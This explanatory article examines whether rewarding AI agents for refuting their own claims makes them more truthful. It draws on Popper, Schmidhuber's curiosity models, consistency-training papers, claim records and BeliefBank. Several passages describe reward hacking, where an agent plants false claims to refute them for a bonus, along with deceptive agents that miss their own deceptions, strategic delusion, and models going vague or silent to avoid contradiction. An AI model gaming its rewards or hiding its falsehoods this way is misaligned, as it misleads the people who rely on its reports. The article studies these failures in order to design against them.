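# Self-falsification and self-critique in AI agents: does rewarding an agent for refuting itself make it more truthful?

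## What self-falsification means and what it is meant to achieve

Self-falsification is an AI agent's deliberate attempt to show that one of its own recorded claims is false. Some researchers have proposed that an agent keep a record of its claims, routinely search it for errors and contradictions, and earn a reward for refuting its own claims. They hope that an agent trained this way will assert fewer falsehoods. Hardly anyone has tested all of this as one system, so most of the evidence for and against it concerns the parts.

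Suppose an agent looks after a company's computers. On Monday it claims that all forty servers in the payments cluster run version 4 of the database software. On Friday it rereads its notes and finds that it also claimed that server K, in the same cluster, runs version 3. The two claims can't both be true, so the agent checks the current inventory, which lists K in the cluster, then logs in to K and finds that it runs version 3. The agent marks Monday's claim as false and receives a bonus.

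The case passes through a loop of five steps.

1. Record: the agent stores each claim, ideally with its date, its source, the agent's confidence in it and a test that could refute it. This store is the claim record.
2. Attack: the agent, or a second model acting as critic, looks for a false claim, either by comparing claims with one another or by testing one against something outside the record.
3. Decide: the agent settles which claim to withdraw, if any. A mistaken attack can make a good record worse.
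4. Reward: a scoring rule pays a refutation bonus for showing that the earlier claim was false.
5. Retrain: developers use the scores to adjust the model, so that whatever earned the bonus becomes more frequent.

An agent can remove false claims from its own notes by recording its claims, trying to refute them and deciding which to keep. Retraining has the larger aim of producing a model that makes fewer false claims.

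A real case closely resembles the Monday example. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) follows a claim that an AI agent entered in the public ledger of AITRAP, a platform populated by such agents, on Monday 19 October 2026. The agent predicted that most links between the platform's problem areas would continue to attach to a single family of posts, as five of the nine existing links then did. Three challenges from other agents forced the agent to rewrite its test until the test set a threshold of one half and required the count to be made at the first snapshot with at least 20 links. In that snapshot, on Sunday 25 October, nine of the 79 links attached to that family, and the agent declared its claim refuted.

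The author earned no bonus for the self-refutation and gave up a stake. Lei and Lei argue that a self-refutation is more credible than a self-reported success because it runs against the interest of whoever makes it. If they are right, a refutation bonus removes that reason for trust. One claim on one platform cannot settle the question, and much of the pressure in this case came from other agents.

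### Models, agents and rewards

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. A model trained only in this way reproduces the patterns in what people write, including their mistakes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) mentions that GPT-3, an early model, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

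An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a search query or a login. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout, so on Friday an agent can use Monday's work only if the software saved it in a file and put it back into the model's input. The claim record is one such file.

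A reward is a number that a scoring rule assigns to a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the rule scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Training shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever raises its score, whether or not the score measures what the developers care about. Evans and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning on clicks could produce falsehoods optimised for clicks, perhaps without the developers knowing. A refutation bonus has the same weakness. If every refutation raises the score and nothing offsets the gain, a model can score well by deliberately making false claims and refuting them later.

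### Truthfulness and honesty

Whether such an agent becomes "more truthful" depends on a distinction that everyday speech blurs. Evans and colleagues define three properties, here in their strictest form, where S stands for any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

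A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. Suppose the agent took Monday's claim from an inventory that was a year out of date, and the claim was false. The agent was still honest, because it believed what it said. Similarly, a company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that colleagues know to be untrue.

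Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something, while anyone with access to server K can check the version number. They also describe a loophole in the honesty standard, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system for stating a falsehood and penalises dishonesty, the system can get the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood.

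*Evolving Deception* (2026) provides some evidence of a related effect. Agents that had evolved under guidance towards deception failed to recognise roughly 30% of their own deceptions, as judged by a separate auditing agent. Agents that had evolved under neutral or honesty-based guidance recognised all of theirs. This does not prove that the deceptive agents believed the falsehoods they failed to flag, and they tended to rationalise their tactics as legitimate moves. Still, a loop that relied on such an agent to report its own falsehoods would miss many of them.

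A system that states nothing is trivially truthful and honest, as Evans and colleagues point out, so any measure of truthfulness needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness. A self-refuting agent has a practical incentive to state nothing, because an empty record of claims contains nothing to refute.

### Why refutation looks like the right thing to reward

Self-falsification is modelled on the philosophy of Karl Popper. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he starts from the observation that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. One black swan, however, refutes it. The refutation follows by modus tollens, the rule that if a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, then the theory is false. A true prediction does not prove the theory true. Popper calls a theory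 that survives its tests "corroborated", and a later test may still refute it.

For an agent, the asymmetry is partly a difference in the amount of work. Confirming Monday's claim takes forty logins, but refuting it takes only one if the agent picks the right server. If a claim covers unlimited cases, such as every server the company will ever install, no amount of checking can confirm it. A counterexample is also convenient to reward because it gives the scorer one definite thing to verify. Supporting evidence is a poorer target because it is too easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports Popper's view that one can find evidence for virtually any theory, and that a test counts only if people agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. AI researchers have applied this idea directly. The agents in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) attach a next step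 and a predicted result to each hypothesis, worded so that a different result refutes the hypothesis.

Popper derives the asymmetry from the logical form of universal statements, but much of what an agent records has some other form. "Server K runs version 3" is as easy to confirm as to refute. "Some machine in this company still runs version 3" reverses the asymmetry, because one example proves it and only a complete search could refute it. A claim can also be irrefutable because it is empty, as in Popper's example that it will rain or not rain here tomorrow. Rewarding an agent for refutations doesn't discourage such claims, and penalizing it for being refuted would encourage them.

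Two further difficulties arise in practice. The first is that an agent could evade refutation of Monday's claim by redefining "the payments cluster" to exclude server K. Popper conceded that such moves are always logically possible, so he proposed a methodological rule against them. That is a good reason to record the test before the result comes in.

The counterexample may also be wrong. Lei and Lei nearly published a faulty one. Their first script compared a shortened identifier with full-length ones, so it could never find a match, and it reported that none of the 79 links qualified. A check against nine links with known labels caught the fault. The corrected count still refuted the claim, but the faulty script would have appeared to refute the claim even if it had been true.

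### What a contradiction leaves open

The clash that the agent found on Friday involves three claims once they are written out separately:

- A. Every server in the payments cluster runs version 4.
- B. Server K is in the payments cluster.
- C. Server K runs version 3.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but then the third must be false. There are eight ways to mark three claims true or false, and the contradiction rules out only the one in which all three are true. A may be false, or B may be false because somebody moved K to another cluster last month.

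Now suppose the agent skips the login and removes the contradiction by rewriting C as "Server K runs version 4". The three claims are now consistent, but they could all be false. K may have left the cluster and be running version 5, while another machine in the cluster still runs version 2.

If three claims, A, B and C, each have a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, then learning that they cannot all be true raises that chance to about 37% for each (0.1 divided by 1 − 0.9³). This is a strong reason to recheck the claims, but it doesn't show which one is more likely to be false. If A instead came from a stale document and had a 40% chance of being false, against 5% each for B and C, the contradiction would raise the chance to about 87% for A and 11% for B and C. A claim record should include where each claim came from, because that information is what makes A the main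 suspect.

Scientists face the same problem on a larger scale. Kyle Stanford, in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, traces it to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment always tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they posited another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Astronomers could not have worked out from the two failed predictions alone which repair would succeed. Popper thought that repeated tests usually reveal where the error lies. An agent that can keep testing can reasonably hope for this, but the idea is little help to an agent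 that can only reread its notes.

Philosophers have also long discussed the gap between consistency and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes Bertrand Russell's objection that even the false claim that Jane Austen was hanged for murder fits into some consistent set of claims. Philosophers who define truth as coherence reply that nobody believes that set, and that only sets people actually believe count. This reply does not help with agents, because an agent with a consistent but false record does act on it.

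*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) describes agents that wrote a diagnosis after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next. In 16 simulated household environments where the agents had become stuck, none of the 121 stored diagnoses mentioned the correct target object, and the agents kept acting on them. A search for contradictions among such notes could find very little, because the notes kept repeating the same mistake.

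*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) explains why it is risky to reward an agent for removing its internal conflicts. It compares two agents, each of which keeps a conclusion that its own self-assessment rejects. The first found two ledger entries with the same identifier and inferred that an invoice had been paid twice. That ledger reuses identifiers, so the match proves nothing, and the self-assessment is right to object. The second agent correctly reasoned that a piece of software has a security hole, and its self-assessment objects only because a normally reliable evaluator issued a misleading warning. The conflict looks the same in both agents, but the first should give up its conclusion and the second should correct its self-assessment.

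Agolli quantifies the point with two imaginary populations of 1,000 conclusions. In both, 100 conclusions are well founded, the self-assessment rejects all 1,000, and the agent keeps 140 regardless. The only difference is that 95 of the 140 kept conclusions are well founded in the first population and 45 in the second. If keeping a well-founded conclusion scores one point and keeping an ill-founded one scores minus one, then making the agent drop everything its self-assessment rejects takes the first population from +50 to 0 and the second from −50 to 0. A rule that works only from the conclusions and the verdicts on them has to treat the two populations alike, so it will damage one of them. An agent can also earn a reward for agreement by corrupting its self-assessment until it approves everything.

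### Correction from within and from outside

The login breaks the tie in the server example by bringing in a fact that was not in the agent's notes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases with no such outside information, where a model revises its answer using only its own capabilities, without feedback from people, tools or other models. The alternative is correction with an outside check, which can be a known answer, a program run, a proof checker, a retrieved document or a person.

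Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction came from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it can't be done in practice, where the correct answers aren't available.

The loop usually needs both kinds of correction. An agent can find the clash between A, B and C by rereading its record, with no new information. To learn which of the three is false, it usually has to consult something else, because rereading won't reveal, for instance, which version of the database is running on server K. The exceptions are claims that the agent can check by reasoning alone. For example, a model can work out whether a proposed solution satisfies a logical formula by going through the formula line by line. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*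 (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the most consistent gains from intrinsic revision on problems of that sort.

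## Proposals for agents that refute themselves

No published design seems to combine a claim record, a refutation bonus and retraining in one system. Researchers and forum writers have proposed these parts separately since 1990. Their designs differ in what the system stores, who attacks it, who decides whether an attack succeeded, and what earns a reward or a penalty.

### Artificial curiosity

The earliest of these designs is artificial curiosity, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber invented and later reviewed in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*. The 1990 version has two neural networks. The predictor forecasts what the agent will sense after each action. The controller chooses the actions, and part of its reward is proportional to the predictor's error. The controller therefore steers towards situations that the predictor gets wrong,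 and the predictor learns from them. *Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes this as a game in which each network minimises the quantity that the other maximises.

This system's only claims are its predictor's forecasts of the next observation, and it keeps no separate list of them. Each forecast is checked against the observation that follows.

Schmidhuber himself criticizes the 1990 reward because it draws the controller to noise, where the error stays high forever and there is nothing to learn. An agent rewarded for refuting itself could have the same problem. If it predicted the exact number of login attempts on server K for each minute, it could refute itself sixty times an hour without learning anything.

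In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward so that the controller profits from the predictor's improvement. He illustrates the idea with a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that the predictor can learn, and each blue box produces random noise. A controller that earns its reward from improvement learns to open the next red box. In its general form the rule is:

reward = E(old model, all data so far) − E(new model, all data so far)

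Here E is a model's total prediction error, and both models are evaluated on the same data, including the latest observation. If a correction fixes one forecast but spoils three similar ones, the total error rises and the reward is negative.

Retesting on the whole history takes a lot of computation, so the systems that Schmidhuber actually built looked only at recent effects. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) criticises the 1990 and 1991 rewards because they are based only on the step the agent has just taken and leave out the model's error on earlier steps. A refutation bonus given for each claim separately has the same weakness, since it doesn't measure how a correction affects the rest of the record.

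Between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber built a version that comes closer to an argument. Two modules, which he calls the left brain and the right brain, can each propose an experiment in the form of a small program and bet on its result. The other module either accepts the bet by making a contrary prediction or declines. The system then runs the program and transfers reward from the module that was wrong to the one that was right. Each module therefore gains most from experiments for which the other makes a confident but wrong prediction. Once the losing module learns to predict the result, neither can gain reward from that disagreement, and both have to look for a new one.

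In simulations, the betting modules' behaviour grew more complex in several stages. Curiosity rewards of this general kind sometimes helped agents reach goals the experimenters had set. Schmidhuber adds that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent perform worse.

Running a program settles each bet, so neither module has to rely on the other's judgment. The winner gains what the loser loses, so errors cannot increase the pair's total reward. A module that deliberately made a false claim would lose points to the other.

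### Asking the same model again

Language models made it easier to attack an agent's claims, because one can ask the model a second question. Ryan Greenblatt (2021), in *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, suggested asking a model questions, asking a "judge" copy of the same model whether the answers were truthful, and training the first copy to give answers that the judge more often rates as truthful. The scheme needs a set of questions but no human labels.

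Greenblatt presumed the method would do little to improve truthfulness. He thought it likely that the model would learn a style of answer that looked truthful to the model itself, and he did not know whether any real gain would extend beyond the training questions. One commenter replied that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, since one could fine-tune the model on the answers the judge accepted. Another had heard of similar experiments that helped, many of them unpublished, but could cite none. Greenblatt planned some quick experiments, but the post reports no results.

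Two of his suggested extensions are bigger changes to the design than they may seem. In one, the judge also reads relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia, which gives it an outside check. In the other, a separate model writes the questions and is trained as an adversary, rewarded for exposing contradictions in the rest of the system.

The forum post *Automating Consistency* proposes testing the reasons a model gives for its claims. Suppose the model claims that all forty servers run version 4, and gives as its reason that last month's upgrade covered the whole cluster. The trainer removes the conversation and asks the model whether the upgrade covered the whole cluster. Separately, the trainer asks whether that fact, if true, would support the original claim. If the answer to either question is "no", the trainer strongly penalizes the original output. The trainer then asks the model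 to justify the statement about the upgrade, and repeats the procedure on the new justification.

The author wants to remove the conversation because a model that has said something false may then "double down" and invent support for it. The post's example is an exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot argued with a user about the film *Avatar 2*. Human raters can mark such behaviour down, but the author hopes that an automatic procedure would do better. Hiding the earlier statement leaves the model nothing to defend, but it can still repeat the same mistake. If it wrongly treats the upgrade as covering the whole cluster in both conversations, it passes. The author called the idea "just a quick thought" and ran no experiment.

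Another forum post, *LLM coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try*, proposes rewording each prompt in many ways and training the model to respond similarly to every version. Its author hopes this would counteract some side effects of reinforcement learning. One commenter doubted that the training would change more than surface outputs, and suggested an easy test, which is to train for consistency and then check whether the model also resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) not used in the training. A second commenter objected that future AI systems are dangerous largely because they are coherent. They would use the method to study dangerous models early, but not to repair systems that the public will use.

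Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the fullest case for training on consistency. They observe that standard training scores each answer separately, so it misses some faults that show only when answers are compared. For example, a model may agree with a user who suggests that the flavouring MSG is safe, and also with one who suggests that it is harmful. They propose a function that scores related answers together, for example 0 if they are factually consistent and −1 if they are not. The same framework covers reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model grades its own outputs and trains towards higher grades. This is essentially the scheme Greenblatt proposed, which others have since built.

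Pres and colleagues concede that a model could satisfy the function by becoming so cautious that it never says enough to contradict itself. They recommend combining the function with rewards for helpfulness and specificity, or limiting how much training can change the model.

Several of the same researchers later built a version in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a language model when its description of its own behaviour matched what it did. In one experiment, the model learned to imitate the flips of 100 named coins, each biased, and then had to state each coin's bias. On coins held out of the consistency training, the fit between the stated biases and the model's own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. In another experiment, the model wrote rules for when it would refuse a request. After training, a separate model that read the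 rules predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%.

The researchers also trained in the other direction, holding the rules fixed and changing the behaviour to fit them. This cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without making it refuse many more harmless ones. So when a description and a behaviour conflict, the experimenters have to choose which one to change, because the reward alone does not determine it.

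These results are the best evidence that training on consistency can produce something valuable, but they depend on what the model's claims are about. A model's statement about its own behaviour is true if it matches that behaviour, so making the two consistent makes the statement true. Training a model to agree with itself about server K doesn't change the server, so its consistent claims can still be false. *KnowRL* (2025) asks a model several times whether it could carry out a given task and rewards it according to the share of verdicts that agree with the majority, so ten wrong verdicts out of ten would receive the full reward.

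### Stores that revise themselves

None of the schemes that question the model again keeps a lasting record. Two writers on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, instead started with the idea of keeping one.

In *From a Debate with a Black Box to a Proposal*, Steven Nuyts observes that chatbots recognised their own fallacies only when he asked. One accepted his argument about the dangers of technology but called nearly the same reasoning fallacious when the subject was space travel. He concludes that the models keep no record of how they reach a conclusion, and proposes an "epistemic memory" that would store the assumptions and inferences behind each one. In the server example, this memory would record that claim A came from last year's inventory. Nuyts does not specify a reward or a penalty, or who would decide when a stored inference has failed.

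*Improving Truth-Seeking in LLMs*, by a physician and lawyer who develops drugs for brain tumours, proposes a more detailed design in which the model consults a verified knowledge base before answering any question. Each entry has a confidence level, a source and a history. Rival claims compete when new evidence arrives, and a well-supported claim becomes progressively harder to overturn, which is why the author calls the mechanism a "ratchet". When good evidence conflicts, the base keeps both claims, lowers their confidence levels and labels the matter unresolved. Difficult cases go to human reviewers or public comment.

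A companion post with almost the same title, *Improving truth seeking in LLMs*, adds scores for claims, from −100 to +100. The type of evidence caps the score at +20 for case reports, +65 for one randomised trial and +85 for several that agree. Suppose a drug has a score of +78 for prolonging the lives of glioma patients, based on data from adults, and a trial in children then finds no benefit. The base narrows the original claim to adults, keeps its score at +78, and adds a separate claim, scored +60, that the drug does not work in children. If the original claim had scored only +30, the bad result in children would instead lower the drug's score for adults to +20. The post gives no formula that produces 20, and the author asks readers for help making the ratchet computable.

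Narrowing a claim after it fails resembles the evasive redefinitions that Popper wanted to forbid. The ratchet is less evasive, because it records the failure in children as a separate claim. But the proposal still lets the base narrow a bad claim each time it fails.

The ratchet also gives "constitutional" status to bedrock knowledge, including the core laws of classical physics, which makes these entries extremely hard to override. Newton's theory of gravity would presumably qualify. Protecting it so strongly would have favoured the astronomers who looked for Vulcan over anyone who doubted the theory.

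Nobody appears to have built either Nuyts's memory or the ratchet. LessWrong rejected all three posts under its rules on AI-assisted writing, so they drew no replies. Parts of the idea exist in working software. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, describes a wiki for software projects in which an agent records each important factual claim with the code that supports it, and revisits the claim when that code changes.

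The nearest thing to the full loop that anyone has built is Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, which Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) present in *When Should Agents Remember?*. After each task, the agent writes a lesson and states when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it. The system then tries the lesson in a temporary state on three groups of tasks:

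- tasks that the lesson should help with;
- tasks that might expose it as too broad, such as superficially similar situations where it should not apply;
- tasks that the agent can already solve.

The lesson enters memory only if the average gain on the first group reaches a set minimum, and the failure rate on the second and the damage on the third stay under set limits. Every test task must have an outside check. If the failures cluster in one part of the lesson's scope, the system narrows the lesson once, tests it again, and rejects it if it still fails. This rule for narrowing is better than the ratchet's because the narrower claim must pass the tests itself.

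Tang and colleagues tested the system on websites, apps, other tools and long-term memory. They report that 3.6% of the lessons it admitted were harmful, a lower rate than in the reflection and memory systems they compared it with. The system continues to monitor lessons after they enter memory, and stops using any that cause too many violations. But the lessons are instructions for acting, so the method tests whether they work and only indirectly whether the agent's statements are true. It also doesn't reward the agent when a lesson fails.

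*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* describes POPPER, a system that automates attempts to refute factual hypotheses. One language-model agent designs experiments that could refute a hypothesis, and the system works through them in sequence. POPPER starts from a hypothesis rather than from a record of the agent's earlier assertions.

### Penalising contradictions or rewarding their discovery

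| Design | What it stores | Who attacks | Who decides | Reward or penalty | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, 1990–91 (Schmidhuber) | A predictor's parameters | The controller | The next observation | Reward for prediction error, later for improvement | Yes, in simulation |
| Betting modules, 1997–2002 (Schmidhuber) | Two modules' programs | Each module attacks the other | A program run | The loser pays the winner | Yes, in simulation |
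| Judge copy (Greenblatt) | No lasting record | A copy of the model | The same copy | Reward for answers judged truthful | Not in the post; others built similar schemes |
| *Automating Consistency* | Claims and their justifications, during training | The model, without the conversation | The model | Penalty for failed justifications | No |
| Epistemic memory (Nuyts) | Conclusions and the reasoning behind them | Unspecified | Unspecified | None | No |
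| Ratchet (*Improving Truth-Seeking in LLMs*) | Claims with scores, sources and history | Rival claims | Evidence rules, sometimes people | None for the agent; claims gain or lose credibility | No |
| Self-CTRL (Pres and colleagues) | Pairs of descriptions and behaviours, during training | Paired prompts | A formula or a panel of model judges | Reward for agreement | Yes |
| Falsification gate (Tang and colleagues) | Lessons with conditions and tests | Targeted test tasks | An outside check | None for the agent; failed lessons stay out | Yes |

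Designs that train a model divide mainly into those that penalise contradictions and those that reward whoever finds them. These two incentives can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each record 100 claims. The careful agent's record contains one contradiction, the careless agent's contains ten, and each agent finds all of its own. If each contradiction loses a point, the careful agent scores −1 and the careless one −10. If each discovery earns a point, they score +1 and +10. Training on the second rule therefore favours the careless agent, even if neither agent planted errors on purpose.

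The penalty has the opposite weakness of discouraging an agent from searching its own record for contradictions. If the agent loses a point only when somebody notices one, searching can only lower its score, so somebody else has to do it, as the trainer does in *Automating Consistency*. Even then, the agent can protect its score by making fewer or vaguer claims, or by repeating the same mistake everywhere. A penalty therefore mostly affects what an agent is willing to write down, while a bonus mostly affects how hard it checks its claims afterwards.

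The penalty may be acceptable, despite its faults, where no better signal exists. In *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Caspar Oesterheld considers whether consistent answers to equivalent questions could measure a model's competence at philosophy, and perhaps eventually serve as a training target. Philosophical answers can't be checked against an inventory, but claims about servers can be checked by logging in, so there is little reason to settle for consistency there.

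In Schmidhuber's curiosity method, a predictor is trained to reduce its errors while a separate controller is rewarded for finding them. The controller cannot write the predictor's forecasts. But a single agent that gets a bonus for refuting itself both makes the claims and looks for errors in them, so it can get the bonus by making errors and then refuting them.

Pres and colleagues face a version of the same problem. Their paper is mostly about reducing inconsistency, but it also proposes "self-red-teaming", in which a model writes prompts intended to make itself break a stated rule. The scores are again 0 and −1, but now the model gets 0 if it breaks the rule and −1 if it doesn't. They suggest keeping the successful prompts and then training the model to refuse them. The order matters because, if the training that rewards a successful attack also adjusted the model's response to it, the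 model could most easily improve its score by breaking its rules more readily.

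## Keeping a record of claims that can be refuted

Suppose the agent that looks after the payments cluster writes in its record, "The database upgrade made the cluster faster." A month later it finds that typical queries take less time than before and the slowest ones take more. It could defend calling the claim true or calling it false, and if one answer earned a bonus, training would push it towards that answer. An entry is only properly refutable if it settles beforehand what would refute it. The same claim could go into the record like this:

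| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cluster's median query time in the test week is at least 10% lower than in the week of 26 October 2026, before the upgrade. |
| Conditions | The test week is the first full week from 9 November in which the number of queries is within 20% of the earlier week's. |
| Date | 4 November 2026 |
| Confidence | 80% |
| Support | A load test of servers C and D on 3 November; the claim that C and D are typical of the cluster |
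| Test | Run the saved query on the monitoring log. A drop of less than 10% refutes the claim. If no week before 14 December qualifies, the claim counts as refuted. |

The first field holds a single claim. If the agent had written that the upgrade made the cluster faster and cheaper to run, a failed test might not show which half was false. Each entry needs a date because server K can run version 3 on Monday and version 4 on Friday, so two entries about it contradict each other only if they describe the same time. When entries do contradict each other, the confidence field helps the agent decide which to doubt first, and the agent can use the support field to find what else to recheck.

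Conditions are harder to get right. They stop the agent from blaming a failure on an unusual week, but the agent can avoid refutation by writing conditions that almost never hold. The deadline in the last row prevents this if the agent is penalized when its claims are refuted. If refutation earns a bonus instead, the agent could write impossible conditions, wait for the deadline, and collect the bonus. A claim that expires untested should therefore earn no bonus.

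### The claim that needed four versions

The AITRAP agent that refuted its own prediction did not manage to write such an entry at the first attempt. Agents on that platform explore six problem areas by adding posts, each of which continues an earlier post, and a post that continues one from a different area counts as a link between the two. The agent predicted that most links would go on attaching to its own family of posts. Lei and Lei regard the first version of the claim as impossible to judge, because it left open what counted as a link, which posts belonged to the family and which snapshot of the data would decide. Each of the three challenges forced a rewrite:

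- Version 2 defined the family as every post descended from one named root.
- Version 3 chose the first snapshot with at least 20 links, and committed the agent to declaring the claim refuted if none appeared by 25 November.
- Version 4, on 21 October, gathered the terms into one text with a threshold of 50%, and added a calibration test.

The calibration test required the counting script to correctly label nine links whose labels were already known, five inside the family and four outside. The faulty first script, which had wrongly counted 0 of 79, labeled all nine as outside, so it got five wrong. The test would have missed this fault if it had used only outside links.

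The corrected count was 9 of 79 (11.4%). When the agent posted its refutation, it tried to mark the claim as refuted, but the platform's software had no such status, so the agent used "not submitted" instead. Two days later, the count was 11 of 82.

Lei and Lei suggest that the claim missed by so much because the platform changed its rewards on 21 October. Over five days, the total number of links grew from nine to 79, while the number belonging to the family grew only from five to nine. Lei and Lei present this explanation as a hypothesis and don't use it to excuse the claim. They recommend that future claims state which version of the reward rules they assume, which amounts to a conditions field.

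The record supports some of what Lei and Lei conclude from the case. Version 4 was public more than three days before the deciding snapshot, on a ledger that nobody can edit, so the agent could not have moved the threshold afterwards. The definitions are less secure because the agents debated them after seeing part of the data, and the calibration test could only check that the script applied them correctly. The 79 links came from only nine creators, and without the three most active, the count was two of 14.

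This is a single case, and one of the paper's two authors, Lei Zhenbing, founded the platform and runs the agent that made the claim. He lost the stake, but a founder also benefits from showing that his platform's claims can fail in public. Agents on AITRAP also create the links that the claim was about, so if refutation had earned a bonus, the agent could have made its own prediction fail by adding links elsewhere.

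### Withdrawing what depended on a claim

When an agent refutes a claim, the conclusions it drew from that claim remain. For example, the agent may have concluded D (server K can take a security patch made for version 4) from A (every server in the payments cluster runs version 4) and B (server K is in that cluster). If A turns out to be false, the agent needs to recheck D.

Researchers built programs for this job decades before language models. Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system in 1979. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes systems of this type as having a problem solver that draws inferences and a truth maintenance system that records them. Each conclusion is stored with a list of the claims that justify it. When the agent withdraws A, the system follows the lists to D and looks for another justification, such as a log showing that the patch has already installed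 on K without errors. If it finds one, it keeps D. Otherwise, it withdraws D and checks the conclusions that depend on D. Withdrawing D removes the claim that K can take the patch without adding the claim that it can't.

De Kleer's own version stores a "label" for each claim. *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems*, a set of lecture slides from TU Wien, defines a label as a set of consistent environments from which the claim follows, where an environment is a set of assumptions. If a contradiction follows from an environment, the system rules out that environment and every larger set that contains it.

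In the server example, A, B and C (K runs version 3) cannot all be true. Suppose D follows only from A and B together. Once the login has confirmed C, D has lost its support, because no permitted set contains all three. The agent can drop D at once, before it knows whether A or B is false. The drawback is the bookkeeping, since 30 assumptions have more than a billion possible combinations, and labels can grow very large.

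These systems need someone to supply every inference in a form a program can follow. They also don't determine whether to give up A or B.

### BeliefBank

A language model can supply claims in plain English with a confidence for each, and a program can use the confidences to choose among them. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) does this with Macaw, a question-answering model, without changing the model's parameters. It stores each claim as a sentence with a label of true or false and a weight between 0 and 1 taken from the model's confidence. A separate list holds weighted rules, for example that a dog has a tail or that nothing is both a bird and a fish.

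A constraint solver then tries to label all the sentences so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Overruling one of the model's answers adds the weight of that answer, and breaking a rule adds the weight of the rule. In one of the researchers' examples, the model answered that a pine was a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose each answer has a weight of 0.9 and each rule a weight of 1. Keeping all three answers breaks the rule that plants are not vertebrates, which the system stores once in each direction, so the penalty is 2. Overruling "plant" adds 0.9, plus 1 for breaking the rule that trees are plants. Overruling "vertebrate" adds only 0.9, so the solver does that.

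A second mechanism gives the model some of its earlier answers along with each new question. For a question about swallows, the system includes three stored beliefs about swallows, chosen either at random or because they would conflict most with a wrong answer. The model first answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but changed its answer to no when the system included the belief that a swallow is not a fish.

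Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 simple facts about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. They measured accuracy with F1, which falls when the model accepts false sentences or misses true ones. They measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the stored beliefs satisfy.

| System | Accuracy (F1, %) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
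| Random reminders on the same topic | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders chosen for likely clashes | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and chosen reminders | 86.6 | 97.0 |

In the second row, random reminders raised accuracy by more than eight points without changing consistency, which is a reason not to treat consistency as a stand-in for truth.

Two features of the experiment help to explain the solver's large gain. The rules came from outside the model, mostly from a database of common-sense knowledge that the researchers filtered by hand, so they worked partly as an outside check. The researchers also labelled only some of the facts by hand and inferred the other labels from the same rules, which favours a solver that enforces those rules. Kassner and colleagues mention that a system could also get the rules from the model, but they expect this to add noise.

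The solver also replaced some correct beliefs with wrong ones. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and enough weak rules about such traits outweighed a strong one, so the solver recorded that a rat is a cat. Reminders could also spread errors. After the model wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of this led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog. When a person corrected the wrong beliefs left after the first tenth of the questions, about six on average, final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

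### When the model has to work out what still stands

An agent that keeps its record as plain text has no solver, so the model must judge which claims still hold after another is retracted. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models on this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. Candidate B has priority, and the model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement about priority and ask again. In half the cases B also has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same. In the other half another candidate scores higher, so the answer should change.

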